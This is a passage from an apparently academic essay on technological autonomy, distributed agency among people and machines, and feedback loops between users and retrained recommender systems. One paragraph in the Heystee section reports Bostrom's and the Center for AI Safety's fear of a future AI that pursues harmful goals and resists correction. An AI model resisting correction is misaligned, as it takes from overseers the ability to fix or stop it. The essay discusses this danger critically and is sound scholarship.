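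Winner grants the objection that needs have always depended on what was available, since nobody in 1700 wanted a telephone. But he replies that companies now plan and stimulate needs far more than before. He accepts that people really have the resulting needs, but argues that these needs are not autonomous because the organisations that satisfy them did so much to produce them.

A more damaging objection is that the power company and NASA cases show some people gaining power over others, which is different from a system taking agency away from everyone. The power companies' executives wanted sales throughout, and they got them by changing what their customers wanted. NASA's managers wanted to keep their organisation and looked for a purpose that would attract funding. Winner often writes that "the system" seeks a mission or discovers a crisis, although he says that he means large groups with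 people "fully present, acting, and thinking". Much of the mystery disappears when these are described as the managers' actions.

This objection applies less to the school example, because nobody wanted pupils to write worse. Yet the testers could see the harm and act on it. The College Board added an essay to its main admissions test in 2005 and dropped it for most students in 2021. Winner says that reverse adaptation is not universal. He suggests testing how common it is by calculating how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending it explains, but he does not attempt this.

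### Systems that nobody understands

As human knowledge grows, each person knows a smaller share of it. Winner uses the term manifest social complexity for a society with so many specialised parts and connections that nobody can understand the whole. People have to trust that the parts usually work and that other specialists know what they are doing. Electronics adds concealed complexity. Clerks once handled bank transfers and travel bookings on paper or face to face, and at each step some person knew what was happening. The connections still exist, but fewer people encounter them because computers now do this work out of sight.

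Insiders have only a little more control over technical systems than outsiders do. Hanks and Hanks observe that inventors, engineers, managers and politicians each understand and control a small fragment of the whole. Scholars have not found a method for putting the fragments together either. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy spent years developing a general systems theory to unite the sciences, but eventually complained that universities were teaching it as another specialty.

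But people can use systems they do not understand. A passenger can fly without knowing how an airline organises its routes, and a cook can run the waste disposal without knowing any plumbing. On this view, ignorance is even liberating, because it leaves time for other things.

Winner replies that this describes utilisation, which means enjoying a product at the end of the process. To use a system in the full sense, people would also help set its goals, take part in its design and choose among alternatives. By that standard, the operators of modern gadgets are "almost totally docile". Even the consumer movement of the 1970s mostly wanted goods so safe and reliable that nobody would need to care how companies made them.

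This describes most consumers well, but ignorance is not the only cause of their docility. A passenger with a degree in aeronautics has no more say over the airline's routes than any other passenger. People can set a target, measure the result and correct it without understanding the whole mechanism, just as a driver can steer a car without knowing how the engine works. They lose control through ignorance when it keeps them from measuring the result accurately or seeing how to correct it.

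Winner cites a 1966 evaluation of the bombing of North Vietnam, written by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body that advised the Pentagon. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks that bombers destroyed, but the counts did not measure whether the bombing had achieved its aim of weakening the North's ability and will to support the war in the South. The institute found "no measurable direct effect" on that ability, and concluded that the raids had strengthened popular support for the government. Commanders could order or cancel raids, but they could not tell whether the raids brought them closer to their goal.

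Analysts did eventually ask the right question, which shows that they could detect the failure. Their remedy was more technology, which is consistent with Ellul's argument. They recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons across the demilitarised zone, expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it, and planned to keep improving it in response.

### Heystee on a society already out of control

Heystee extends Ellul's argument to criticize current warnings about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American advocacy group, fear that a future AI system could pursue harmful goals and resist correction. Heystee accepts that this may happen but objects that Bostrom and the Center look for the danger in one identifiable machine, assume that people can still redirect AI development, and treat the loss of control as a future event. Heystee argues that a technological society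 already pursues efficiency, whatever its members might want on reflection, and can't be switched off because it includes nearly everything they do. On this view, calls to pause AI research have at best a marginal effect.

Heystee uses "out-of-control" to mean behaving against human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to bring the behaviour back in line with them. "Rogue" would be the wrong word because it suggests an opponent. Schools and employers train people to work efficiently, and most people take part willingly, perhaps because they believe efficient methods help them reach goals they have freely chosen.

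If people willingly take part and like the results, the society does not obviously act against their purposes. Heystee can answer that the society has shaped those purposes, but then the whole case depends on reverse adaptation, whose extent nobody has measured. The contrast with earlier societies is also doubtful. Heystee follows Ellul in holding that traditional communities fitted their techniques to a shared idea of the good life, but a serf who used the lord's mill may not have shared that idea.

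Heystee also concedes that technique has no separate existence, although Ellul writes as though it demanded and decided things. It exists only as people practise it and as machines carry it out. Ellul himself warned in *The Technological System* against treating technologies as if they were human. So people act at every step, and if agency means the capacity to act, they have kept it. But they may have lost control over the combined result. Heystee allows that individuals can oppose technique, and that enough of them might change the direction of society in a way nobody can foresee.

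### The people who choose

Voluntarists hold that identifiable people make choices at each step of technological change. In Winner's account of their view, there are always particular people behind modernisation and industrialisation, including industrialists such as James Watt, who improved the steam engine, and Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors. Governments decide what to subsidise, tax and forbid. Chinese opponents of modern technology in the nineteenth century held it off until political conditions changed. On this view, the history of technology is a collection of particular choices, some of which people imposed on others.

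Winner finds this view eminently reasonable but still has doubts. Scholars who praise free choice often describe industrialisation, sometimes in the same book, as overwhelming and irreversible. Both descriptions can hardly be true without some account of how they fit together. He also calls it "an odd freedom" if people can only ever choose the next step in technical expansion, and asks how much such a choice is worth.

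The physicist Werner Heisenberg made this doubt more specific in August 1945, after hearing that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. His colleague Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, was distraught. Heisenberg argued that if Hahn had not discovered fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. Similarly, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had a telephone in 1876. If someone else would have made the discovery anyway, the discoverer acted but had little influence over whether it was made.

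Hahn still influenced when fission was discovered. He and his colleague Fritz Strassmann found it at the end of 1938, and if they had found it a few years later, the bomb might not have been built until after the war. An argument that considers only the long run leaves out such differences. Winner asks whether Ellul assumes what he claims to discover, since Ellul studies the whole body of techniques at a level where individual acts do not appear and then concludes that individuals are insignificant. The voluntarists' argument has a similar weakness, because listing people who made choices does not show that any of them chose the combined result.

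### The Kaiser and the railway timetable

Winner tests the argument on a man who seemed to have as much command over a technical system as anyone could. He takes his account of Germany's entry into the First World War from the historian Barbara Tuchman. The Schlieffen plan, which officers had been preparing in stages since 1892, called for a swift attack in the west as part of a war on two fronts. The army had to call up, equip and transport two million men. One of its forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. The schedule fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

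On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II declared general mobilisation. Later that day his ambassador in London reported that Britain might be willing to keep France neutral, which would leave Germany with one front or perhaps no war at all. The Kaiser ordered Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to stop the westward advance and send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and an army sent east would be a disorganised mob without supplies. Winner interprets this to mean that the Kaiser knew enough to start the mechanism but not to stop it.

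Tuchman, however, also reports evidence that the army could have halted the plan. According to *War Classics*, an article on her book in The Past, this evidence came from the chief of the Railway Division, who showed after the war that the railways could in theory have made the change. He may have wanted to defend his department, and a demonstration on paper does not prove that staff officers could have managed it overnight. But if he was right, the trains did not deprive the Kaiser of control, and he believed he had none because Moltke told him so.

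Winner remarks that the evidence was no comfort to the Kaiser on the day. That is true, but the remedy depends on whether the railways could have changed course. If they could, the Kaiser needed a second opinion from someone who understood the timetable. Otherwise, only a different plan, prepared long before, would have helped.

The Kaiser's order also combined a veto on the advance in the west with a demand for control, since sending the whole army east meant directing it to a new target. Moltke's objections, about supplies and improvised deployment, apply mainly to the move east, so the army might have been able to halt even if it could not redirect. The lack of an alternative also resulted from a human decision, because the general staff had scrapped its eastern deployment plan in April 1913.

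Holger Herwig's history *The Marne, 1914* maintains that no government cited a military timetable as forcing its decision to go to war. The blog post *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) reproduces the passage. In his account, civilian leaders weighed their options and chose war, and deployment plans took over only afterwards. If Herwig is right, the plan restricted what the leaders could do next but does not explain why they went to war.

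### Losing agency and losing the overview

The premise about complexity is the strongest. Nobody has an overview of a modern society's techniques, and even a ruler depends on specialists to say what is possible. Techniques do require one another, which makes refusal harder but not impossible. Reverse adaptation happens, although some of the best examples show managers reshaping other people's goals to serve their own. Automatism, as Ellul stated it, fails because somebody must decide what to count before any calculation can begin.

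It follows from these premises that people lose their overview of the system, but not that they lose their agency. The Kaiser still gave an order, Moltke refused it, and the railway staff ran the trains. Losing the overview leads to a loss of control only under further conditions. In Vietnam, nobody was measuring what the bombing was supposed to achieve. In Berlin, the Kaiser had the authority to give the order but could not check whether his staff were able to carry it out. Other people later identified the particular causes of both failures, which a general theory of technique would not have revealed.

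## Distributed agency: action shared among people and machines

An emperor, a general staff, railway workers, a timetable and thousands of trains moved the German army west in August 1914. Defenders of the distribution thesis think that asking whether the emperor still commanded the rest assumes too large a role for one man. But they disagree about what else can count as having acted.

### Whatever makes a difference

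The widest definition of an actor comes from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour developed with Michel Callon and John Law. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) summarises the theory as holding that an actor is whatever makes a difference, and that researchers therefore have to find out case by case which things are actors. The test is to compare what happens with the thing and without it. Drivers slow down near a school if there is a speed bump in the road, so the bump is an actor. A hammer is also an actor, because driving in a nail without one is a different job.

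For Latour, a thing can allow, encourage, hinder or rule out an action, roles that fall between causing the action outright and merely forming the background to it. He did not claim that a hammer wants anything or forces anyone to use it. The online course provider FutureLearn explains this with Latour's example of a shooting. A shooting needs both a gun and a gunman, and having the gun changes what an angry person sets out to do. Someone who wanted only to hurt an enemy may end up killing them. Latour rejected both the view that blames guns for killings and the view that the gun is a neutral tool and only the person holding it is to blame.

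Latour in effect attributes influence to objects. A complete list of his actors would include everything that influenced a result but would not show which of them had control. For example, a speed bump outside a school slows every car, but if the school moves to another street, council workers have to dig up the bump and build a new one.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes how two pilots and their instruments together complete a task that none of them completes alone. The task is part of landing a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Hutchins, who is also a pilot, had observed crews on more than 100 flights, but he presents a stylised version of the procedure in an airline's manual, not a record of one flight.

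Designers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight. At low speeds it produces too little lift, and below a certain speed it stalls and no longer holds the plane up. As the plane slows, the crew therefore extend panels called slats and flaps from the front and back of the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Fast air would strain the panels if the crew extended them too early, so they must make each change close to the right speed while busy with many other tasks.

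About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, the pilot opens a booklet of printed cards to the page for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. At that weight, the plane needs at least 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps also at 15 degrees. It should land at 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot who is flying repeats them. Each then slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.

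Later, as the plane slows and the needle falls towards the first bug, the flying pilot calls out the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves a handle to the matching label. They do the same at the later bugs. On the final approach, each pilot compares their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down." This means the plane is 4 knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute, so it will reach the ground in about 43 seconds. The same pilot reports any error of more than 5 knots.

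A pilot who looks at the dial during the descent only needs to see the needle near the second bug and know which wing setting goes with it, without recalling the number 177. Hutchins concludes that "speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds" but are part of how the whole cockpit remembers them. The information passes from the card to a spoken number, the position of a marker, a called setting, a handle and finally the wing, and no single pilot or instrument carries out the whole sequence.

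Nobody planned every part of this system. A fifth, orange marker shows the target speed on the final approach, and its base is about 10 knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the marker, pilots can tell that they are within 5 knots of the target. An engineer who had worked on a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width of the base. The draughtsmen had made it wide enough to find and narrow enough not to hide the scale.

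Hutchins's description explains errors that a study of the pilots' memories would miss, even if, as a critic could argue, the pilots do the remembering and the instruments help them. If the pilot opened the booklet at the wrong weight, both sets of bugs would match each other and the card, so the cross-check would not reveal the mistake. The easiest way to catch it would be to compare the weight on the card with the weight display a few inches above the card. Hutchins defines a cognitive system by how it stores and transforms information, and studies the cockpit as one such system. He does not define an agent or credit the instruments with intentions.

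### Cognitive assemblages

In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, the American literary scholar Katherine Hayles (2018) takes the idea of a network partly from Latour but emphasizes the parts that process information. She defines cognition as "the process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning" and calls anything that does this a cognizer. Cognizers include plants, which are minimal ones, humans, who are very capable ones, and computers, which range from simple programs to elaborate networks with sensors. A cognitive assemblage is a shifting network in which human and technical cognizers exchange information and direct the material forces they depend on. The publisher's page for Hayles's *Unthought* gives city traffic control, drones and trading algorithms as examples.

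Under this definition, Latour's speed bump is not a cognizer, because concrete does not interpret anything. A traffic light that stays green longer when its sensors detect a queue would qualify. In the Right Click Save interview *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles calls it a "disastrous mistake" to think that only human agency is at work in such assemblages. A financial regulator who made this mistake might look only at traders' decisions and overlook losses that arise when their trading algorithms react to one another.

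Hayles tests the idea on "Taroko Gorge", a poetry generator by Nick Montfort. The program picks words at random from lists of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech and fits them into set patterns, producing lines about crags and coves that scroll down the screen. Hayles says that the computer has beliefs, desires and intentions, such as the intention to execute its code, and that the programmer does not control the lines that appear. The first claim uses "intention" loosely, since by the same reasoning a thermostat intends to open a gas valve.

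The second claim is true of each line but not of the poem as a whole. When the writer Scott Rettberg substituted a different vocabulary, the program began to produce lines such as "zombies contaminate the processor". Whoever can edit the word lists decides what sort of poem appears, although nobody picks the next line. Similarly, ranking engineers can change what sort of video does well without picking any viewer's next one.

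### Rival accounts of who acts

Analytic philosophers such as Donald Davidson and John Searle connect agency with intention. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages correctly by following English instructions. The person understands none of the messages, so Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is not understanding. By that standard, a recommender need not intend anything to predict that a viewer will share a video. This account preserves a distinction people need in ordinary life between a driver who aims at a pedestrian and a brake that fails.

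It is harder to say which beings have the right kind of intentions. Timaite and Castelle cite the objection that a standard based on how human adults think may exclude children. In *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency*, Pickering, Engen and Walland (2017) offer a compromise in which people have "conscious" intentionality and machines have "programmed" intentionality, which follows rules fixed in advance. This compromise suits hand-written software better than a trained ranking model, because nobody wrote the model's rules.

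Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another and to machines when they decide whom to hold accountable for an act, rather than a property that individuals have in larger or smaller amounts. They call this "social licensing", a term from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues. As linguistic evidence, they note that some languages, including Samoan, mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which can give anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

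They conclude that it makes no sense to talk of the "increasing agency" of AI models, and that such talk suits companies because it can shift blame from the developer to an opaque model. The second point is plausible, but the first goes too far. Researchers can measure how often software finishes a task without help, as OpenAI did in 2026, whether or not anyone calls the software an agent. A company's engineers can change its ranking formula even if the whole public blames "the algorithm". But people do create some powers by attributing them to someone. A captain can settle an argument in the cockpit partly because the crew and the airline recognise the captain's authority.

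The philosopher Jörg Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, regards AI as a continuation of what people do. People wrote most of the text that a translation program learns from, so the data carry their meanings and purposes. The algorithm also has a purpose, because it is a set of instructions for solving a problem that somebody wanted solved. Noller rejects the views that AI is an imitation of human intelligence, a mere tool, something like a person, or something that will merge with human reason. Unlike spectacles, a tool that extends the wearer's sight, AI runs on data that its users help to produce.

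This account leaves open whose agency the machine extends when people's purposes conflict. Noller remarks that filter bubbles, in which a system shows people only what is likely to interest them, manipulate users mainly for the commercial benefit of the institutions that built the system. When a feed keeps a viewer watching an hour longer than she intended, it extends the agency of the company's executives at the expense of hers.

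In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo treat a platform and its users as a single agent. They define an agent as any system whose action changes at least one variable in its environment. An agent is autonomous if its own internal processes choose its actions in response to what has happened to it, and goal-driven if its choices achieve some outcome better than random choices would. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, and so is an excavator together with its driver, though the excavator alone is not because it needs someone to operate it.

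A social machine includes people among its parts, who interact through a structured interface to do what no part could do alone. In the ESP game, a computer shows the same image to two strangers who cannot communicate, and they score when they type the same word. The players want points, but their play also gives the machine accurate labels for its images, because the obvious way for strangers to agree is to describe the picture. Cristianini and colleagues analyse YouTube in the same way. Its viewers want entertainment or information, and may want to spend as little time as possible getting it. The recommender raises clicks and expected viewing time, while its designers may have wanted something else, such as useful videos.

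To identify the goal of such a machine, they use the management theorist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. Taken literally, this makes every regular effect a purpose. If a feed makes its viewers watch more and sleep less, then by this principle causing tiredness is as much its purpose as raising viewing time. A better test is to disturb each result and see whether the system restores it. If viewers lose interest in one kind of video, the retrained model will recommend other kinds that they watch for longer. If they find a way to sleep well without watching less, the model will not adjust to keep them awake. By this test, viewing time is a goal of the system and tiredness is a side effect.

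### One recommendation under seven accounts

Suppose a viewer opens the example video feed and sees the political rant above the cooking lesson. The accounts of distributed agency disagree about who put the rant there.

| Account | What counts as an agent | Who put the rant first |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-network theory | Whatever makes a difference | The viewer, the creator, the engineers, the model, the formula, the phone and the rant itself |
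| The cockpit as a cognitive system | No definition; the object of study is a system that stores and transforms information | The log, the model, the formula and the people, as one system |
| Cognitive assemblages | Chiefly cognizers, which interpret information and make selections | The viewer, the creator, the engineers and the model, but not the glass of the phone's screen |
| Agency as intention | A being that acts on its intentions | Nobody, if the act was showing this rant to this viewer; the engineers, if it was showing whatever scores highest |
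| Agency as ascription | Whoever people hold accountable | "The algorithm", according to the viewer; the company, according to a journalist |
| Extended human agency | People, whose purposes machines carry further | The company's staff and millions of earlier users, through the formula and the log |
| Social machine | A system whose actions change its environment | The platform and its users, as one agent |

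These writers disagree most about whether the model acted. Latour and Hayles can say that it did, while Searle would deny it. For Noller, the model extends other people's actions, and for Timaite and Castelle, the answer depends on who is speaking and in what setting. The viewer's role is almost as uncertain. According to the network accounts, she is a participant because her past viewing helped to select the rant. On the intentional account, she did not choose the recommendation, because she meant to watch videos, not to train a model.

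People who hold different theories of agency can agree about who was able to steer the feed, because none of these definitions affects what would have changed the list. The lesson would have come first if an engineer had cut the weight on sharing far enough, but the order would probably have been the same if the viewer had skipped one more rant last week.

### From shared action to shared control

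Somebody can control a system even when many parts act together in it. Cristianini and colleagues argue that no part of a social machine can control it, and that there is no "homunculus", or little person inside, in charge, but some of their own examples do have somebody in charge. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, more than 2,000 workers are active at any time. A customer who wants a million images labelled controls the work but can divide it among these workers, who need not know what the labels are for.

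An ant colony can choose a good site for a new nest although no ant directs the others. The colony reaches a target, so it has some control that no member has. A traffic jam also results from many separate decisions, but no driver or group of drivers is aiming at it. Distributed action can be controlled by one party, by the group, or by nobody, and telling which requires further facts about the network.

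In the cockpit those facts favour shared control. The card gives both pilots the same target, and both can see the needle that shows how far they are from it. The procedure specifies who must speak up about an error, and the flying pilot can correct it with the throttles and controls. If the pilots disagree, the captain decides. They also have the same interest in the result, since they are both on the plane. But they do not choose the target speeds, which other people calculated, and federal rules or airline policy require nearly every step that Hutchins describes.

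The participants in a recommender feed have no shared reference that they can all consult, and their goals differ. The company wants viewing time, the creator wants an audience, and the viewer may want to be in bed by eleven. The viewer cannot see the model's weights or its predictions about her, and the engineers cannot tell from the log whether she was glad she watched. No procedure requires anyone to tell her that she has stayed up past her bedtime, and there is no one whose authority both she and the company accept.

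Her position is closer to that of a passenger on the MD-80. The pilot selects a card based on total weight, including the passengers', so together the passengers influence the landing speed without having any say in it. The comparison fits the data viewers supply just by watching, but it somewhat understates their control, since they can also block creators and follow accounts.

Inside the company, however, the executives and ranking engineers are something like a crew, because they share a target and have a way to settle disputes. Cristianini and colleagues count mainly the users as participants and discuss the designers separately, which is why they can say that no participant controls the whole. If the machine also includes the executives, some of its members have far more control than the rest.

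Cristianini and colleagues also use game theory to argue that once a social machine settles into a Nash equilibrium, individual users can do nothing to change it. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy, but a player can still change and accept a worse outcome, and many players can change together. More importantly, the company can change the rules of the game, for example by no longer rewarding shares, and the old equilibrium may then disappear.

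Their doubt about the designers is better founded. To get a chosen result from the whole system, designers have to find rules and incentives for individuals that together produce it, and engineers know how to do this only in special cases such as auctions. A company trying to reduce misinformation on its platform may therefore change its rules several times without success.

### Machines and the people who own them

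Several critics object that theories of distributed agency distract from the people with the most power. *Accidental Agents* (Crowley, 2022), a book on ecological politics, reports their case and defends the theories. Two of these critics, Alf Hornborg and Andreas Malm, argue that network theorists confuse acting with causing. Malm gives the example of a meteorite, which makes a difference where it lands but does not act, because it has no mind. Hornborg accepts that objects can limit or prompt what living beings do, but insists that acting for a purpose differs from "merely having consequences". Without that distinction, he argues, people cannot expose the exploitation behind economic growth.

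Feminist sociologists have made a related point about accountability. Timaite and Castelle report that Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans might deflect attention from what humans do. Writing later about autonomous weapons, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber argued that people must still be able to state how humans and machines differ. A news story saying that an algorithm fed a teenager violent videos may be accurate in Latour's sense, but it omits the executives who set the goal and the engineers who wrote it into the formula.

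Crowley replies that the critics misread their main targets, the political theorists Jane Bennett and William Connolly. Connolly reserves "complex agency" for humans and calls simpler things "proto-agents". Bennett writes that important human needs such as health would take priority in any political community she can imagine. Both want people to act more wisely by noticing what else shapes the results of their actions. Connolly calls for general strikes across whole regions, although Crowley concedes that the militants in his examples are all human.

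Crowley holds that agency can be both distributed and decisive. A strike, for example, depends on workers, phones, a strike fund and a factory gate. Together they can stop production, which none of them could do alone, but they don't control the factory.

Latour answered the charge of ignoring power by saying that power is what needs explaining. Baboons have to keep renewing their alliances through grooming and favours, because they have little else to hold a group together. Human rulers also have walls, locks and account books, which help maintain their power without their constant effort. An account that leaves out such objects cannot explain why some people stay in charge for so long. Similarly, a company's control over its feed depends on servers, logs and contracts as well as its executives' orders.

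This is a good answer to the claim that network theory cannot describe power, but a weaker one to Casper's worry, because a researcher can follow the theory and still leave the owners out. Under the theory, anything that makes a difference is an actor, so a server and its owner have equal standing. To distinguish them, the researcher also has to ask which one could have ordered a different ranking.

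## Feedback between users and learning systems

When a recommender system predicts that a viewer is likely to watch a video, it ranks the video higher, which itself makes the viewer more likely to watch and the prediction more likely to be correct. Engineers can change the ranking, but they do so using viewing logs that their earlier rankings helped produce.

Predictions could change the outcomes they were meant to predict long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast that had enough authority and so change the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term performativity for a prediction's influence on its own target. This influence can make a prediction wrong. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch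 to that road and fill it.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a published poll that gives a candidate 40% leads to a vote of 45%, and one that gives 60% leads to a vote of 55%. Some figure between 40% and 60% must then, if published, lead to a vote of exactly that figure.

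### How retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. The usual theory assumes that data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution as D(θ) because it depends on θ (theta), the parameters of the deployed model. At each retraining, engineers collect data from D(θ) and pick the new θ with the smallest average error on those data. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, because it already has the smallest possible average error on the data that its own use produces.

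In one of their examples, the outcome is a single number, 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the feedback. Suppose the outcome is the hours of political clips that a viewer watches each week. Left alone, she would watch one hour. The feed shows her as many hours as the model predicts, and each hour shown adds half an hour to what she watches, so ε is 0.5. The first model learns from her undisturbed viewing and predicts 1. Under that model she watches 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 hours, so the second model predicts 1.5. The third predicts 1.75, and the predictions settle at 2, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

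| Prediction | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Third model | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Fourth model | 1.875 | 4 | 8.125 |
| Tenth model | 1.998 | 10 | 113.3 |
| Stable point | 2 | None | −2, but retraining moves away from it |

When each hour shown adds a full hour of viewing, every retraining raises the prediction by one hour, so no prediction is stable. When it adds more than an hour, the prediction grows faster with each retraining. Viewers have only so many hours in a week, so the growth would stop at some limit that the formula leaves out.

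In the general theorem, ε is the most that the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number γ (gamma) measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ equals β, so the threshold in the example is 1. Without these assumptions, retraining may never converge. For example, if predictions below one half lead to an outcome of 1 and all others lead to 0, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

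At the stable point, the viewer watches two hours, one from her undisturbed taste and one from the feedback loop. Nobody chose the second hour, since the engineers asked only for accurate predictions and the viewer watched what was in front of her. If ε were 0.9, her viewing would settle at ten hours, nine of them from the loop. The prediction error would not reveal the loop's effect in either case, because the model correctly predicts how long she watches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

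An engineer can still detect the loop from how the predictions changed. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that two retrainings are enough to do this in a model of this kind. The prediction rose by 0.5 and then by 0.25, and the ratio of the second step to the first is the feedback strength, 0.5. Subtracting the loop's contribution from the second prediction, 1.5 − 0.5 × 1, gives one hour, the value without feedback. Once the prediction stops changing, there are no new steps to compare, so the company needs records of its earlier models or has to deliberately change the current one.

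Hardt also shows that engineers can stabilize a strong loop by penalizing large predictions. When ε is 1, a suitable penalty halves each new prediction, so the predictions go 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and settle at 1 instead of rising forever. But the penalty makes the model less accurate, since it ends up predicting one hour when the viewer watches two.

Feedback may also be stronger for some videos than for others, which can reverse the order of a viewer's measured tastes. Suppose that without feedback she would watch 1.2 hours of cooking lessons and one hour of rants, and that the feedback is 0.2 for lessons and 0.5 for rants. By Hardt's formula, her viewing settles at 1.2/(1 − 0.2) = 1.5 hours of lessons and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 hours of rants, so rants now rank first in the log.

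### Many users, creators and platforms

The one-number example has a single viewer, a fixed stock of videos and one company, but in a real feed creators also adapt to the ranking. Perdomo and colleagues cover a similar case, in which loan applicants learn what raises their score in a bank's model and change their number of open credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining can still converge if the applicants' adjustments are small enough for the theorem's condition to hold. Creators do much the same when they stretch a video to raise its expected viewing time, but they also invent new kinds of video, which is harder to treat as a small adjustment.

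The basic theory also assumes that a model always leads to the same data, regardless of earlier models, which is doubtful for tastes that build up over years. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model deployed so far, with music playlists as the example, and proves that a broad class of learning methods still reaches a form of stability. When several companies retrain at once, each changes the data that the others collect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report conditions under which such systems converge too. They also describe a simple market in which a monopolist can steer its users the most, while two companies with interchangeable services cannot steer them at all, although feeds are seldom interchangeable for someone whose friends all use the same one.

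In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) propose a field of study for feedback loops on this scale. They define coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. People have always adapted to their technologies and changed them in turn, but recommenders reach far more people at once, companies can retrain them with little human oversight, and their logs preserve people's choices.

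Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish effects on individual users, on items such as products or posts, on the model, and on the system as a whole. These effects can run in opposite directions. A shop that recommends what similar customers bought may lead each customer to buy a wider variety of products, while customers as a group converge on the same popular ones. Advice that is good for each individual can also produce a bad collective result. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps directed drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways.

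Pedreschi and colleagues do not regard users and recommenders as equal partners, although the word "coevolution" suggests that they are. They observe that a few large companies own the "means of recommendation" and tune their recommenders for profit. Outsiders also lack the data to study the feedback loop properly, because they can usually see what users chose but not what the platform had recommended just before or how often it retrained the model.

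### Narrower lists and changed wants

A viewer who watches two hours of political rants a week may have come to want more politics, or she may only be watching what the feed offers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops that change a person's characteristics from loops in which earlier predictions change the data for the next model. The second kind can occur without changing anyone. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime. The officers discover more crime there because they are present, so the program sends them back. The crime records become less and less realistic, even if residents behave as before.

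A company could test whether a feed has changed a viewer's tastes or only narrowed what she sees by restoring what the feed had dropped. If cooking lessons return and she watches them as eagerly as ever, her tastes have stayed the same. If she has lost interest, her tastes have changed, but she might have tired of cooking anyway, so the company would need to compare her with similar viewers whose feeds never narrowed. A narrow feed can also keep people from finding out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their preferences from what they try, and shows that this learning may fail when their experiences are too alike. For example, someone who has only seen loud, fast cooking videos cannot tell whether she dislikes cooking or just that style of video.

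Simulations suggest that narrowing is common, but its cause is not always clear. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices with eight recommender algorithms, retrained monthly. The variety of what each person consumed fell over time in every setting, including the one in which nobody followed the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the whole explanation. When the simulated people choose for themselves, they pick from a set in which 40% of the items come from their own past favourites and another 40% are generally popular, which may itself produce some narrowing.

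Collective narrowing depended more on the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over all items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The changes on the Last.fm data were much smaller.

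*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, and the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure titles. This is evidence against the view that better recommenders must concentrate everyone on the same hits. But all the researchers worked for Netflix, and they compared a newer recommender with an older one, not with having no recommendations. Their measure of concentration also does not show whether anyone's tastes changed.

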